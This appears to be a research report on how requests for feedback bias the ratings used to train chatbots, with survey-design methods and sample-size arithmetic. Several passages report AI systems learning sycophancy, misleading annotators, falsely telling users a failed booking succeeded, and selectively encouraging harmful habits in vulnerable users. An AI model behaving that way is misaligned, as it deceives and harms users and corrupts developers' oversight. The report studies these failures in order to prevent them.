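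Shapira and colleagues use "sycophancy" to mean agreement with a user's false belief. To test whether real reward models favour it, they took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models.

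Reward models scored agreeing replies higher on average than truthful ones for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating more replies and picking the one with the highest score increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

A few emphatic complaints can outweigh a lot of mild politeness, because the result depends on the average of the log-odds, which gives lopsided verdicts extra weight. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, 55% of people prefer the agreeable answer to the correct one, but in the tenth, 95% prefer the correct one. The agreeable answer wins nine of the ten comparisons, yet its average log-odds are −0.11, which slightly favours correct answers. This is another reason to worry about critics who stay silent, since their complaints are the ones that would offset the politeness.

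Training usually happens in rounds, and developers prefer to compare answers from the current family of models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that models differ in how they write, so the most useful data come from closely related models. If a chatbot becomes more flattering in one round, people will therefore be judging more flattering answers in the next. If every round multiplied the odds of flattery by only 1.5, the share of flattering answers would rise from 10% to 14%, 20%, 27% and then 36%. A developer who noticed could break this loop at any point, for example by penalising flattery or keeping the model close to an earlier version.

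When the chatbot also asks for the feedback, training on that feedback can change how it asks. A model rewarded for approval may learn to do better work, but it may also learn to ask just after a success, or in a tone that makes criticism feel rude, since either might raise its ratings. The model wouldn't need to plan this, because training would make such requests more common if they happened to earn better ratings.

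### Models trained on users' approval

The best-known case began with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company started withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Such data can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

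Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the users had responded well. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too good at winning approval.

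OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had released several changes together, and it thought the chatbot's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A live experiment at Meta measures this more cleanly. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart on a reply, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict those hearts. They added it, with varying weight, to rewards for helpfulness and safety, then randomly assigned users to one of three chatbots.

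| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The chatbots trained for hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also said goodbye more often, because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to receive one. In some conversations, the chatbot trained with the heaviest weight on hearts said goodbye in reply after reply while the user was still typing.

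The reward model predicted user approval very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions closely tracked the hearts that users left (a correlation of 0.95). But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals, since people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

Han and colleagues counted every message without a heart reaction as a negative example. This treats a user who was too busy to react the same as one who was misled. It also gives great influence to the kinds of conversation where people leave hearts, such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

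*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users who heard about the error tended to give bad feedback, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead.

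The users in that setting couldn't see that the booking had failed, so their satisfaction was sincere rather than polite. If the chatbot had asked for a rating at that moment, even a candid user would have given it five stars.

Another experiment gave the chatbot notes about people who had come to it with personal problems. Some notes suggested that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the researchers had those users reward it for encouraging harmful habits. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The change would hardly have affected the average rating, and standard tests for sycophancy often failed to detect it.

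Williams and colleagues wrote the scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, and they concede that one setting was unrealistic and that the simulated feedback is plausible only for a minority of real people. In the Meta experiment, which had real users, the model added exclamation marks and unnecessary goodbyes, which are much less harmful than encouraging someone to take drugs. But Meta also kept a strong reward for safety during training and looked for different things.

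### From flattery to an interviewer effect

None of these chatbots asked anyone to judge it. The thumbs and hearts were just part of the interface, and the simulated users responded to the chatbot's work, not to a request. The results show that training on approval can produce a model that seeks approval, but not that people approve more readily when the model itself asks, which is what an interviewer effect would add.

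Shapira and colleagues come closest to addressing this question. They conjecture, but haven't tested, that models will become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. Someone who believes a myth will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it, while a separate rater may know better. Feedback inside a chat nearly always comes from the person who asked, so the conjecture would apply fully to it. However, the cause they propose is people's preference for answers that match their own beliefs, rather than courtesy towards the chatbot.

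People may also answer differently because they know they are teaching a machine. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people changed their responses when they believed an AI would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm they approved of. A request for feedback that mentions training could make the feedback harsher or kinder, depending on what the person wants the AI to learn.

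The tweet experiment suggests a way to test whether the asker's effect on ratings carries over to the trained model. A developer could randomly assign users to be asked for a rating by the chatbot itself or by a plain form, then train one reward model on each set of answers. If the two reward models scored the same replies differently, the asker would have affected the training signal. The developer could then train a chatbot with each reward model and have people who had used neither chatbot compare them. If they found no difference in flattery or accuracy, the inflated ratings would distort the company's statistics without harming its models.

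The result of such a test is hard to predict. In Meta's experiment, the chatbots trained for hearts ended about half as many of their replies with a question. Users left hearts when a conversation felt finished, and a question keeps it open. But if the chatbot collects star ratings itself, training might reward asking, and the chatbot could learn to ask for approval more often.

### Do paid comparisons avoid the problem?

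An interviewer effect poses little risk to a company that trains mainly on paid raters' comparisons. Neither answer they compare contains a request, and goodwill felt equally towards both doesn't affect which one a rater chooses. In Meta's experiment, paid annotators' comparisons supplied the helpfulness reward, which had more than twice the weight of the hearts even in the version that weighted hearts most heavily.

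A neutral form removes the asker but leaves the rater's tastes and blind spots in place. Flattery is still a concern, because a rater can prefer the more pleasing answer without wanting to please the chatbot. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which models learned through RLHF to mislead paid annotators about facts and computer code.

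The protection is also weaker for contractors who chat with a model before judging it because, like users, they both write the questions and rate the answers.

User feedback can matter even when a company gives it little weight. Meta's middle version gave hearts a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and its chatbot still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the one trained without hearts. Han and colleagues accepted that version as a reasonable balance because the goodbyes weren't repetitive and helpfulness fell only slightly.

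Developers increasingly train models on tasks with checkable results, such as code that either passes its tests or fails, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human preferences may become less central as a result. Politeness doesn't bias test results. But no such check exists for whether a reply to a grieving or angry person struck the right tone, and Meta's users gave hearts most readily in that kind of conversation.

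## Which ways of asking reduce the bias?

The most useful changes are probably having someone or something other than the chatbot ask the question and hiding which model people are judging. Asking people to be honest does little. Nobody appears to have tested any of these designs on a language model that asks about its own work, so the evidence comes from surveys of people, studies of older chatbots, and ordinary evaluations of AI.

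Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort their answers only when four conditions hold. They have someone in mind, believe this person could learn their answer, think they know which answer the person wants, and expect a different answer to have bad consequences for them or somebody else. A user who types "great, thanks" to a chatbot may meet all four, even if the only consequence is a moment of awkwardness. A way of asking reduces the bias if it removes one of these conditions, so the right choice depends on whether the user is thinking of the chatbot, its engineers or an employer who might read the chat.

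### Changing who asks

Using a plain form instead of having the chatbot ask for feedback is meant to reduce users' politeness towards the chatbot. It also prevents the chatbot from leading users with praise or a flattering summary.

The experiments in which machines asked about themselves give only mixed support for this, but the studies of review chatbots are more encouraging. Those chatbots drew higher ratings than forms did even when a third party was asking, so replacing one friendly chatbot with another may not reduce the bias.

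The main drawback of a form is that it collects less detail than an interview. Someone who ticks two stars out of five hasn't explained what went wrong, and some people never open the form. A developer could keep some of the detail by collecting the rating on a form first and having an AI interviewer ask for reasons afterwards. The interview could still change the reasons people give, but not the rating.

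If users are being kind to a company's staff, the company's own form won't reduce the bias, but a survey from an independent research firm might. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to get honest answers, describes a stronger version called an obfuscated follow-up, in which researchers contact the same people again with a survey that seems unrelated. For example, a week after someone used a chatbot, a research firm might ask them about several pieces of software, including that one. This is close to the friend's question in the opening example. But some people won't respond, others will have forgotten the details, and the researchers have to justify hiding the connection.

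### Asking people who weren't in the conversation

Outsiders who read a transcript have no relationship with the chatbot to protect. They also don't know how the conversation felt.

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) measured how much this matters. In 1,920 conversations, people acted out an emotional situation with one of four chatbots, then rated the chatbot on qualities such as empathy and likability. Three outsiders then read each conversation and answered the same questions, and GPT-4 also rated the conversations. The table shows how closely the outsiders' and GPT-4's scores followed those of the people who had chatted, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

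| | Human readers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for individual conversations | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Average scores for the chatbots | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Human readers could tell good chatbots from bad ones on average, but were poor at telling which conversations had gone well. The people who chatted with the bots rated them differently depending on whether the situation was happy or unhappy, but the readers' scores showed no such difference.

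Some of the gap is probably random error. The readers' agreement on the overall rating was only 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement. With agreement this low, the average of three readers' ratings could not correlate much above 0.5 with anything. More readers would therefore help, and GPT-4 may have done better partly because it was more consistent.

Svikhnushina and Pu treat the ratings from the people who chatted as the target. If those people rated too generously, a reader who disagreed with them may have been right, and a model that closely matched their ratings would have reproduced the bias. The study can't show whether the ratings were too generous, because it has no independent measure of how good each conversation was.

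Feelings are a clearer case, because the person who has them is the best available authority on them. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels for the emotions in people's posts with the writers' own labels. Agreement ranged from 0, no better than chance, to 0.45, whether the outsiders were people or language models. A developer who wants to know whether a reply comforted someone has to ask that person.

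Outsiders are more useful when users don't notice a harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that a classifier had flagged as potentially disempowering, meaning they might distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to act against their own values. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Encouraging users to be more candid wouldn't solve this problem, because they may have sincerely liked the conversations.

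A company might save money by having its own model read the transcripts, but that model may also be biased. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions and favoured answers from their own model even when names were hidden. Showing the names reduced this preference by about 8%, so the judges were probably responding to familiar style or reasoning.

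Names mattered much more in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025). When the researchers put false labels on the text, Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51%. But in that study too, each of the three models chose its own text 45% to 50% of the time when there were no labels, compared with a third by chance. It is therefore sensible to use judges from other companies as well as to hide names.

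### Comparing two answers

Asking people to compare two answers cancels out any kindness they feel equally towards both. It doesn't help when people know something about one answer that makes them want to favour it, as the men in Bangalore did.

A single word can have a similar effect. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The items in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour and in their labels, "old" and "new". Up to 77% of people preferred the "new" item. People also rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other. This makes it more plausible that the word "new" explains part of the Bangalore result.

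Comparing every answer with a fixed reference creates another problem. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) asked 77 paid raters to score chatbot replies for readability and coherence. Raters who saw a reference reply already scored at 100 gave scores that were generally more consistent, but also closer to 100. A developer could mistake that consistency for accuracy when the raters were only starting from the same number.

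Comparisons also give less information, because even if 70% of users prefer answer A to answer B, both may be bad. Users have to read two answers when they wanted one, and if they can't choose a tie, some will pick at random.

### Hiding which model it is

A well-known name can raise or lower the expectations people bring to a rating. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested this with 162 people and six models from the GPT and Claude families. Before starting, each person saw a page introducing a model by name, with scores for abilities such as reasoning. A third of them saw the model they were about to use, a third saw a more capable one, and the rest saw a less capable one.

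Before using the model, people who had seen the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen the unflattering one. Everyone then worked with the model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. The gap narrowed but didn't close. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not the description.

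People's opinions changed according to whether the model had met their expectations, and showed no clear relation to the quality of the finished work. The second result is less certain because GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human raters. The human raters agreed with one another no better, partly because the work was hard to score.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that anyone who relies on users' judgements should hide the model's identity or measure what users expected. Hiding it is easy when paid raters compare two unlabelled answers. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, went further and told its 94 lay raters only after the study that an AI had written the replies. But someone who opens ChatGPT knows whose product it is, and an experienced user may recognise a model by its style. Hiding the name also doesn't remove politeness,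 because an unnamed chatbot can still ask users to rate it.

### Choosing the words

People can mention a fault more easily when asked "What, if anything, would you change?" than when asked "What did you like about my answer?", which invites praise. The words "if anything" avoid implying that there must be a fault. A balanced scale also helps, because offering as many unfavourable options as favourable ones makes criticism look like an ordinary answer.

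Asking about faults first makes sense because people often answer only the first part of a double question. But this order could add its own bias, since a happy user may invent a small complaint to be helpful. The tweet-labelling experiment showed that the order and layout of questions can change answers, but not which order gives the truer picture of a chatbot. A developer can at least put the two questions in separate messages and ask half of users about faults first and the other half about strengths first, so that one fixed order doesn't shape the whole dataset.

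Questions about events may be safer than questions about quality. "Did you have to correct anything?" lets a user report a fault without passing judgement, which fits the advice from the Indonesian health centres. But the answer will leave out faults the user never noticed, and a user who corrected one comma may still have been very happy with the result.

A chatbot can also say that it welcomes criticism, but asking people for honesty did little to reduce the bias in Bangalore. Bursztyn and colleagues found mixed evidence for forgiving wording, such as telling people that many others behave the same way. In one study, it made people's answers about voting modestly more accurate. Another study tested it on four sensitive topics and found no consistent benefit. In a third, it made the topic seem more sensitive.

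A chatbot that says "Most people find mistakes in my work" may also create a demand effect in the opposite direction. Bursztyn and colleagues advise keeping such introductions under 25 words and avoiding moral adjectives such as "responsible". Dell and colleagues mention that Chavan built user studies around dramatic stories to encourage people to criticise. Such stories might make criticism feel like part of the activity, though busy users are unlikely to want one while getting help with a tax return.

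An AI system can also ask people what other users would think, in the hope that their answers will reflect their own opinions. In one election study, asking people how their friends and family would vote predicted the result better than asking how they would vote themselves. This works less well when people don't know what others think, and most users have never watched a stranger use a chatbot.

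### Keeping an AI interviewer to a script

Scripted neutral probes are meant to reduce the interviewer's influence on answers. After every answer, the interviewer might ask only "Can you tell me more?" or "Can you give an example?", as one of the three chatbots in the 2023 workplace study did. The script keeps it from agreeing with the respondent or suggesting a reason for a complaint.

Instructions alone don't reliably keep interviewers neutral. An early study for *AI Conversational Interviewing* compared five interviews about politics by GPT-4 with six by students. The interviewers had instructions not to judge answers or suggest any. GPT-4 still told one person, "Your definition of politics is quite insightful", and it made two-thirds of the comments that judged an answer. The students made three-quarters of the comments that suggested one.

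GPT-4 also often failed to follow up on surprising or unclear answers, although it had done so in earlier tests. The researchers think small changes to its instructions may have had unintended effects. Eleven interviews are too few to show whether people or machines follow rules better, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But newer models have also asked about two things in one question when told not to. A developer who needs neutral questions should therefore have software choose them from an approved list.

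Even a neutral question can bias the results if the interviewer asks it selectively. If "Can you tell me more?" follows every complaint but no praise, users may learn that complaining takes longer, so the software should ask it after both. But fixed probes are less useful than tailored ones when someone says something unexpected, and people get tired of repetition, as they did in the study of 450 AI interviews.

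### Anonymity that people can believe

Anonymity protects people who fear that criticism will have consequences for them, such as an employee who might hesitate to criticise an assistant their manager chose. Anonymity does less for people who want to spare the feelings of the chatbot or its engineers, because anonymous criticism can still hurt.

A promise of anonymity works only if people believe it, and they have reasons to doubt it. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that worker IDs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, looked anonymous but could reveal who people were. They also cite a finding that postcode, sex and date of birth are enough to identify 87% of Americans. A chat transcript may contain far more, such as the user's employer or details of a divorce.

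Credible anonymity therefore requires separating the rating from the conversation. Some political researchers have gone further by using anonymous petitions, where they could see how many people in each group had signed but not who. A company could likewise record only how many users were dissatisfied each day. But it then wouldn't know which answers had dissatisfied them, couldn't ask anyone for details, and would find it harder to remove fake ratings.

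Promising anonymity is popular, but the evidence that it reduces bias is limited. People seem more willing to admit to drug use or tax evasion when researchers assure them of anonymity, but an experiment with money-sharing games found no significant effect. Heavy reassurance may even make people wonder what there is to worry about. For a star rating, one plain sentence about who will see it is probably enough.

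### List experiments

A list experiment hides each person's answer inside a total. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 2,000 pilot users were disappointed with its assistant. It randomly chooses 1,000 of them and asks how many of these statements are true, but not which ones:

- I used the assistant on a phone.
- I used it for work this week.
- I have also used another company's assistant.

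The other 1,000 see the same list with a fourth statement, "The assistant's work disappointed me." Because the company divided the users at random, the two groups should have about the same average for the first three statements. Any difference comes from the fourth:

estimated share = average count with the extra statement − average count without it

If the averages are 1.65 and 1.40, about 25% of users were disappointed. Someone who answers "two" has admitted nothing. (Someone who answers "four" has admitted everything, so researchers try to choose statements that are rarely all true of the same person.)

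A list experiment assumes that people count truthfully and that the extra statement doesn't change how they respond to the others. It is also much less precise than a direct question, because only half the users see the extra statement and the other statements add random variation. Blair and colleagues calculate that if half of people have the trait, a list experiment needs 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question to 2,000.

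In a small study, a biased direct question can still give a better estimate than a list experiment. According to Blair and colleagues, a list experiment with 1,000 people is likely to come closer to the truth only if the direct question's bias exceeds about 5.5 percentage points, or 4 points with 2,000 people. They found that the bias on sensitive subjects is usually below 10 points and sometimes about zero.

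Showing everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement on only one of them, roughly halves the variance. Comparing two versions of an assistant is much harder. With 2,000 people in all, a list experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true shares differed by more than 20 percentage points.

In a survey after Kenya's 2007 election, a direct question and a list experiment gave similar figures for how many people had received money from a party or politician. But the list experiment gave a higher figure for how many had let the money influence their vote. People seem to have been willing to report what had happened to them, but less willing to report how they had responded.

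Higher figures aren't always more accurate. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against individual records, and direct questions were more accurate in both. In a study of Ugandan firms, about 18% of the tax evasion reported through lists was false, compared with 5% for direct questions, which the researchers blamed on confusion. A company with millions of users can make up for the loss of precision, but more users won't help if many of them misunderstand the task.

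### Randomised response

Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, uses chance to hide each answer. In one simple version, users privately flip a coin before answering the question "Did the assistant's work disappoint you?" They answer truthfully if the coin lands heads and say yes regardless if it lands tails. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" came from disappointment or the coin.

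About half of users will say yes because of the coin, and the other half will give their real answer. The company can work backwards:

estimated share = (share who said yes − 0.5) ÷ 0.5

If 1,250 of 2,000 users (62.5%) say yes, the estimate is (0.625 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 25%. Dividing by 0.5 doubles any random error in the share who said yes. The table compares the methods when 25% of people were disappointed. The figures for lists use the typical variation that Blair and colleagues found in past studies.

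| Method | Margin of error with 2,000 people (95%) | People needed to match 2,000 direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±1.9 points | 2,000 |
| Randomised response with a coin | ±4.2 points | 10,000 |
| Two lists | ±5.6 points | about 17,500 |
| One list | ±7.9 points | about 35,000 |

Randomised response works less well in practice than in theory. One meta-analysis found that it raised reports of stigmatised behaviour by an average of 11 percentage points. But when Bursztyn and colleagues looked at studies with individual records, the estimates were often far from the truth. In one set of experiments, more than 79% of people said they completely understood the instructions, yet fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them anonymous. People with nothing to hide may also refuse to say yes when the coin toss requires it.

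A developer can apply the same idea to preference data by having software reverse some choices at random before storing them. Under the rule in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), the software keeps each choice with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1), where a smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. If ε is 1, the software keeps about 73% of choices and reverses the rest.

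Suppose 62% of users prefer answer A. After the reversals, the data will show about 55.5% preferring it. The correction, which *Some Questions on Randomized Response Technique* (2015) gives for Warner's original design, is:

true share = (recorded share − (1 − P)) ÷ (2P − 1)

This recovers the 62%, but the developer needs about five times as many comparisons for the same precision. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) shows that developers can also estimate rewards from choices protected this way. A list experiment can't provide such training data because it produces only a total for the whole group.

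The error is larger when the software has to protect everything one person contributes. According to the analysis in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), the error grows with the square root of the number of choices per user, so it would be ten times as large with 100 choices each as with one.

Software that reverses choices protects users' privacy, but doesn't automatically make them more candid. Users choose before the software changes their answer, so the reversals can make them more candid only if they know about them and trust them. Even then, a user who feels sorry for the chatbot has no more reason to criticise it than before.

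### Matching the design to the channel

List experiments and randomised response are not worth the effort for most star ratings. They make more sense when an honest answer could harm the user, such as when employees judge an AI system that their employer requires them to use. The table lists simpler starting points for the main feedback channels, based mostly on evidence from other settings.

| Channel | Designs that fit | What they cost or leave unsolved |
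|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side comparisons by paid raters | Hide model names; randomise the order of the answers; allow ties | Raters may recognise a model's style or prefer flattery |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons | Have outsiders read a random sample of conversations, including ones without ratings | Outsiders miss what users felt and may see private information |
| Robots that run their own evaluation | Collect ratings on a plain form away from the robot; ask about events | People may still be kind to the robot's makers |
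| Interviews by an AI | Collect any rating on a form first; have software choose neutral probes and use them after both praise and complaints | The interviewer can't tailor its questions to surprising answers |
| Rating requests inside a chat | Use a plain form at random moments; store ratings separately if users may fear consequences | Without the conversation, staff can't trace a complaint to its cause |

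## How can a developer measure the bias that remains?

A developer can measure the bias by randomly assigning who asks each user for a rating, then comparing the average ratings. About 400 users per asker are enough to detect a small effect. Finding out whether the bias hides bad work usually takes several times as many, and correcting the ratings of a live product is even harder.

### An experiment with planted errors

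Suppose a company wants to test an assistant called Alder. Each participant reads a page about a family's weekend trip, which lists the budget, a child's nut allergy and the opening hours of several museums, and then works on a plan with Alder. The finished plan comes from a set that Alder wrote earlier, so the researchers know exactly what it contains. Half the participants get a sound plan, and the other half get one in which the researchers have planted three errors, such as a visit to a museum on a day when it is closed.

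Once the participant has read the plan, a computer randomly assigns the rating request to Alder in the same chat, another company's model in a new window, or a plain form. The question is always "How good was the plan?", and participants always answer by clicking one to five stars, which avoids comparing spoken ratings with clicked ones.

The average ratings might look like this:

| Who asks | Sound plan | Flawed plan | Difference |
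|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4.3 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| A different model | 4.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| A plain form | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

Each estimate is a difference between groups:

shift for sound plans = 4.3 − 4.1 = 0.2

shift for flawed plans = 3.6 − 3.0 = 0.6

average shift = (0.2 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.4

contrast lost = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

The last figure matters most to a developer because it means that the difference between sound and flawed plans shrinks by more than a third when Alder asks. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the asker depends on the quality of the work.

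The ratings collected by the different model help to explain the shift. Here, ratings rise by an average of 0.2 stars when any chatbot asks instead of a form. They rise by another 0.2 when the chatbot asks about its own work, and only this second increase looks like politeness towards Alder.

The errors have to be noticeable, because someone who doesn't notice that the museum is closed isn't giving five stars out of kindness. The researchers can first check whether other people notice the errors, as Dell and colleagues did with their degraded video. They should also count everyone who reached the rating stage, including people who closed the form without answering. Otherwise, a form that annoys satisfied users into leaving would make Alder's ratings look inflated.

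The experiment measures bias only relative to the form, so if participants are kind to the company on the form too, it will miss that part of the bias. Participants are also planning somebody else's trip, so they may care less about the errors than real users would.

### How many people it needs

For a comparison of two groups, the usual approximation is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

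Here d is the smallest effect worth finding, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If d is 0.2, which is a fifth of a star when ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the formula gives 392. A more exact table, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test*, gives 393, or 525 for 90% power.

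The 1999 experiments, with 10 people per group, had only about a 7% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

Alder's experiment therefore needs 393 people per asker, or 1,179 in all. Half of each group can rate flawed plans without weakening the estimate of the average shift, as long as the analysis compares the askers separately for flawed and unflawed plans.

The interaction needs more people because it combines four averages, each from half as many participants. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, works through the arithmetic. If N people are split equally between two askers and two levels of quality, and σ is the standard deviation of ratings, the standard errors are:

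average shift: 2σ ÷ √N

interaction: 4σ ÷ √N

The interaction is therefore twice as uncertain. If it is also half as large as the average shift, it is four times harder to distinguish from zero and needs 4², or 16, times as many people. The penalty is smaller when the shift varies more with quality:

| Shift for sound plans | Shift for flawed plans | People per asker to detect the average shift | People per asker to detect the interaction |
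|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 393 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 393 | 1,572 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 393 | 6,288 |

Testing the interaction in the last row with three askers requires almost 19,000 participants. A company that ran only the basic experiment would have about a 10% chance of detecting it. Gelman's calculation implies that statistically significant estimates from that experiment would be more than three times too large on average.

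Testing the two kinds of plan separately can mislead a developer. If Alder's request significantly raises ratings of flawed plans but not of sound ones, it may seem to have hidden the errors. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns that one result can fall just inside the threshold for significance and the other just outside it, so the two effects may barely differ. Even when the second condition removes an effect completely, detecting that difference takes at least twice as many people in each cell as detecting the original effect.

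The study would need fewer participants if each one rated both a sound plan and a flawed plan. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, measuring the interaction takes only a quarter as many participants, though each does twice the work. But participants may guess from the contrast what the researchers are looking for.

### Checking ratings against behaviour

Outside the laboratory, nobody plants errors on purpose, so a developer has to look for other signs of quality. No AI company appears to have published a live-product test that varies who asks users for their ratings. Anthropic has compared interviews with usage records, but that comparison covered how people work, not how they rate Claude.

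The closest published work comes from a university team. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) studied a cooking and home-repair assistant that was available to Alexa users across the United States for a year. The assistant asked for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end of each conversation. Users rated 16.7% of about 30,000 conversations, and the average rating was 3.44.

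People who finished a task gave an average rating of 4.17, while people who never started one gave 3.05. The ratings did reflect progress through the task, but only loosely. The correlation between the two was only 0.26, and that was the strongest for any of the 39 conversation features.

Ferreira and colleagues also had three annotators rate 100 of the transcripts. The annotators' average rating was 2.7, compared with 3.4 for the users, and the researchers attributed the difference to the annotators' stricter standards. But the sample contained 20 conversations at each level of user rating, so the users' average for those conversations was 3.0. The gap on the same conversations was therefore about 0.3 points. Any of three things could explain it: users were polite, annotators were strict, or the transcripts didn't convey what the conversations were like.

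A chatbot company could use several kinds of behaviour in this way, and all of them can mislead:

| Record | What it might show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the conversation | Interest in the work | People also write more when they have to correct mistakes |
| Whether the user kept the answer | The work was usable | People keep errors they haven't noticed, or rewrite the text somewhere the company can't see |
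| Return visits | The user found the assistant worthwhile | Habit, an employer's rules or flattery can bring people back, while a perfect answer may leave no reason to return |

In the Alexa data, for example, reaching the steps of a task was associated with higher ratings, but spending more turns on the opening greeting was associated with lower ones. A simple count of messages would not have distinguished between the two.

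Behaviour is more informative when the company also randomises who asks. For example, 20,000 users might decide whether to keep a document, after which the assistant asks a random 10,000 of them for a rating and a form asks the rest. If 60% of each group kept the document but the average rating is 4.2 for the assistant and 3.9 for the form, the asker probably caused the difference. The company can also check which ratings better predict behaviour. If 80% of the people who gave five stars on the form had kept the document, but only 70% of those who gave five stars to the assistant had, then five stars given to the assistant is a weaker predictor of keeping the document.

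Past choices can also reveal wishes that people don't put into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI given data on people's choices matched their decisions about three percentage points more often than one given their written instructions. The data worked better for 46% of people and the instructions for 28%, so past choices are not always the better evidence.

Ratings of specific answers are a weaker substitute for behaviour, because people are still telling the developer what they think. But they can reveal influences that people don't mention. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that three features missing from its survey of priorities (length, formatting and the language of refusals) were related to ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities the survey covered.

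### Rotating the interviewers

A company can't measure interviewer variance with only one AI interviewer. It could randomly assign users to different models, and to different instructions for each model. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* cites research in which instructions alone dramatically changed what an AI interviewer asked.

Suppose 20 AI interviewers each collect ratings from 500 randomly assigned users, and ratings within each group have a variance of 1. Chance alone would give the 20 averages a variance of about 1 ÷ 500, or 0.002. If their actual variance is 0.012, the remaining 0.010 comes from the interviewers:

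ρ = 0.010 ÷ (0.010 + 1) ≈ 0.01

The average across all 20 interviewers then has a margin of error of about 0.05 stars. A company that used only one of them should allow for an error of about 0.2 stars, however many users it asked.

These figures assume 20 unrelated interviewers. Four models with five sets of instructions each would give 20 combinations, but all five versions of one model may behave similarly. The company should estimate the variation between models and between instructions separately. With only four models, the estimate of variation between models is very rough, because the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from about half to almost four times the observed spread. Ivey and colleagues used one model for all five of their interviewers, so their study can't show how much the choice of model matters.

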